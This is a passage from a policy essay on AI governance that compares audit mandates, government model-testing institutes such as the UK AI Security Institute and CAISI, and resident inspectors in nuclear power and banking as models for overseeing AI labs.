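Wright and colleagues couldn't establish that this number reflected widespread lawbreaking. The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides whether its software does. An employer that decides the law doesn't apply doesn't have to say so. A missing audit could mean that the company used no such software, had reasonably concluded its software wasn't covered, or was breaking the law. Wright and colleagues named this result "null compliance".

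Nearly all the audits found in the study reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers' discretion could also explain the pattern, since a company that got a bad result could decide that the law had never applied to it, or stop using the software and post nothing. If so, the mandate produced a public record of mostly favorable results. The study can't separate these explanations.

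In a December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement, the New York State Comptroller's staff re-examined 32 companies. The city had found one case of non-compliance among them, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential cases. The city had received only two complaints about such software in two years, which isn't surprising, since applicants can't easily tell that software rejected them.

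AI statutes leave less room for this evasion because they define labs by thresholds for revenue and for the computing power used in training. The July FRONTIER Act would also create a public registry of developers, so outsiders could see who had registered. But labs calculate their own computing totals, and a model trained more efficiently can fall below the threshold and still be just as dangerous. The bill would let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them.

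The hiring law's weak penalties are a less useful guide to AI. Few employers had much to fear from the city, whereas a lab that defied the FRONTIER Act could face daily penalties. But with AI as with hiring, outsiders can't use a mandate to tell who is hiding bad results unless they know who had to be tested and when.

### Separating testers from enforcers

If labs restrict access because findings bring penalties, one remedy is to have the testing done by a body that can't impose them. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA partly because it can't penalize them. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) seem to fit this approach, since both are government bodies that test labs' models by agreement.

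The UK institute is part of the government's technology department. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute is not a regulator. The government's published memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, both from 2025, are voluntary and create no legal duties. The institute gives its findings to the lab, which decides what to do about them. But the founding document also describes plans to share information with policymakers and international partners, so a serious finding may not stay within the institute.

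CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024 and cover access to major models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then, officials had renegotiated the earlier agreements under the direction of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Labs give CAISI models with the safeguards removed, which is deeper access than most private evaluators get.

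Testing and enforcement are much less separate in the US than in Britain. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls, the power used to shut down Fable 5. CAISI did not find the jailbreak that led to the shutdown, but a lab has no obvious assurance that the department would ignore a similar one if CAISI found it. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's existing practice of approving models before release. If so, labs have little choice about taking the tests, even though they are nominally voluntary.

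The rules for this process are also unclear. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out in October that the administration had not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped labs from sharing them with foreign governments. A ban on such sharing would harm the UK institute's work more than any lab's fear of a lawsuit would, because the institute depends largely on American models.

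The argument for giving these institutes statutory powers is that voluntary cooperation is unreliable. In April 2024, months after leading labs had agreed to let governments test their models, Politico reported that most had not given the UK institute access before release. In November 2024, the UK's technology secretary said the government would make the voluntary agreements binding and the institute independent, but it has not yet done so.

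A legal power is of limited use to an institute that lacks the staff to exercise it. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a compulsory testing gate "binds in proportion to CAISI’s capacity". If CAISI couldn't keep up with releases, it would have to delay them or approve them without adequate testing. But with so few labs to cover, a government-run service could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

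Giving the institutes powers to compel evaluation could also make labs less candid with them. A lab's engineers can treat a tester without such powers as a colleague, but they would probably bring a lawyer to a meeting with an inspector. The evidence for this comes mainly from fields such as aviation. Neither AI institute has had such powers, so their own record can't show whether labs would respond this way.

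These arguments are partly compatible, because the power to compel access is separate from the power to punish what it reveals. A law could require labs to admit the institute but let the institute pass findings to regulators only in defined cases, such as an imminent catastrophe or a flaw the lab refuses to fix. Labs would then have less to fear from showing more. But regulators would sometimes be denied information that would help them prove a violation, and a lab could exploit that by taking its worst problems to the institute first. The three bills in Congress would instead combine the two powers, the SAFE AI Act most of all, because it would let CAISI limit how fast a lab's models improve.

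### Inspectors who stay

Two industries have long had government inspectors working full-time on company premises, as the SAFE AI Act proposes for labs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power site. Its rules are close to what Sam Altman promised evaluators. A plant must give inspectors office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Nobody at the plant may announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to, so staff have less chance to prepare.

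The NRC also addresses the two gaps that a mandate for AI labs would most easily leave open. Plants must document serious safety problems, their causes and the repairs, and failing to do so is itself a violation. The NRC normally doesn't fine a plant for a minor violation if the plant corrects it and records it in its own tracking system. Managers therefore have little reason to hide small problems from an inspector, who publishes the findings anyway.

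Even this system can fail badly. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC had resident inspectors there but had not understood the warning signs. It had also let the plant run several weeks past the date by which NRC staff had wanted it shut for inspection. The operator later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the lid's condition, and agreed to pay $28 million.

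Bank examiners also work inside the largest US banks, but they keep their findings secret. A bank can't publish its examination report, and a private plaintiff must normally ask the regulator for it. This makes it legally safer for a bank to be candid, but it hides the examiners' mistakes as well as the bank's. In 2010, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency learned of about 700 whistleblower complaints concerning sales practices at Wells Fargo and failed to follow them up properly. Employees went on opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The regulator took no public action until 2016 and acknowledged its failure the next year.

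Inspectors at Davis-Besse and Wells Fargo had access and warning signs but didn't act on them, and a right of entry would not have solved that problem. AI evaluators may find it even harder to act on warning signs. A nuclear inspector can compare a valve with an approved design, but an evaluator at a lab often has no standard for how many staged attacks a monitor should catch. Until such standards exist, government evaluators would depend on the lab's engineers to tell them what is normal.
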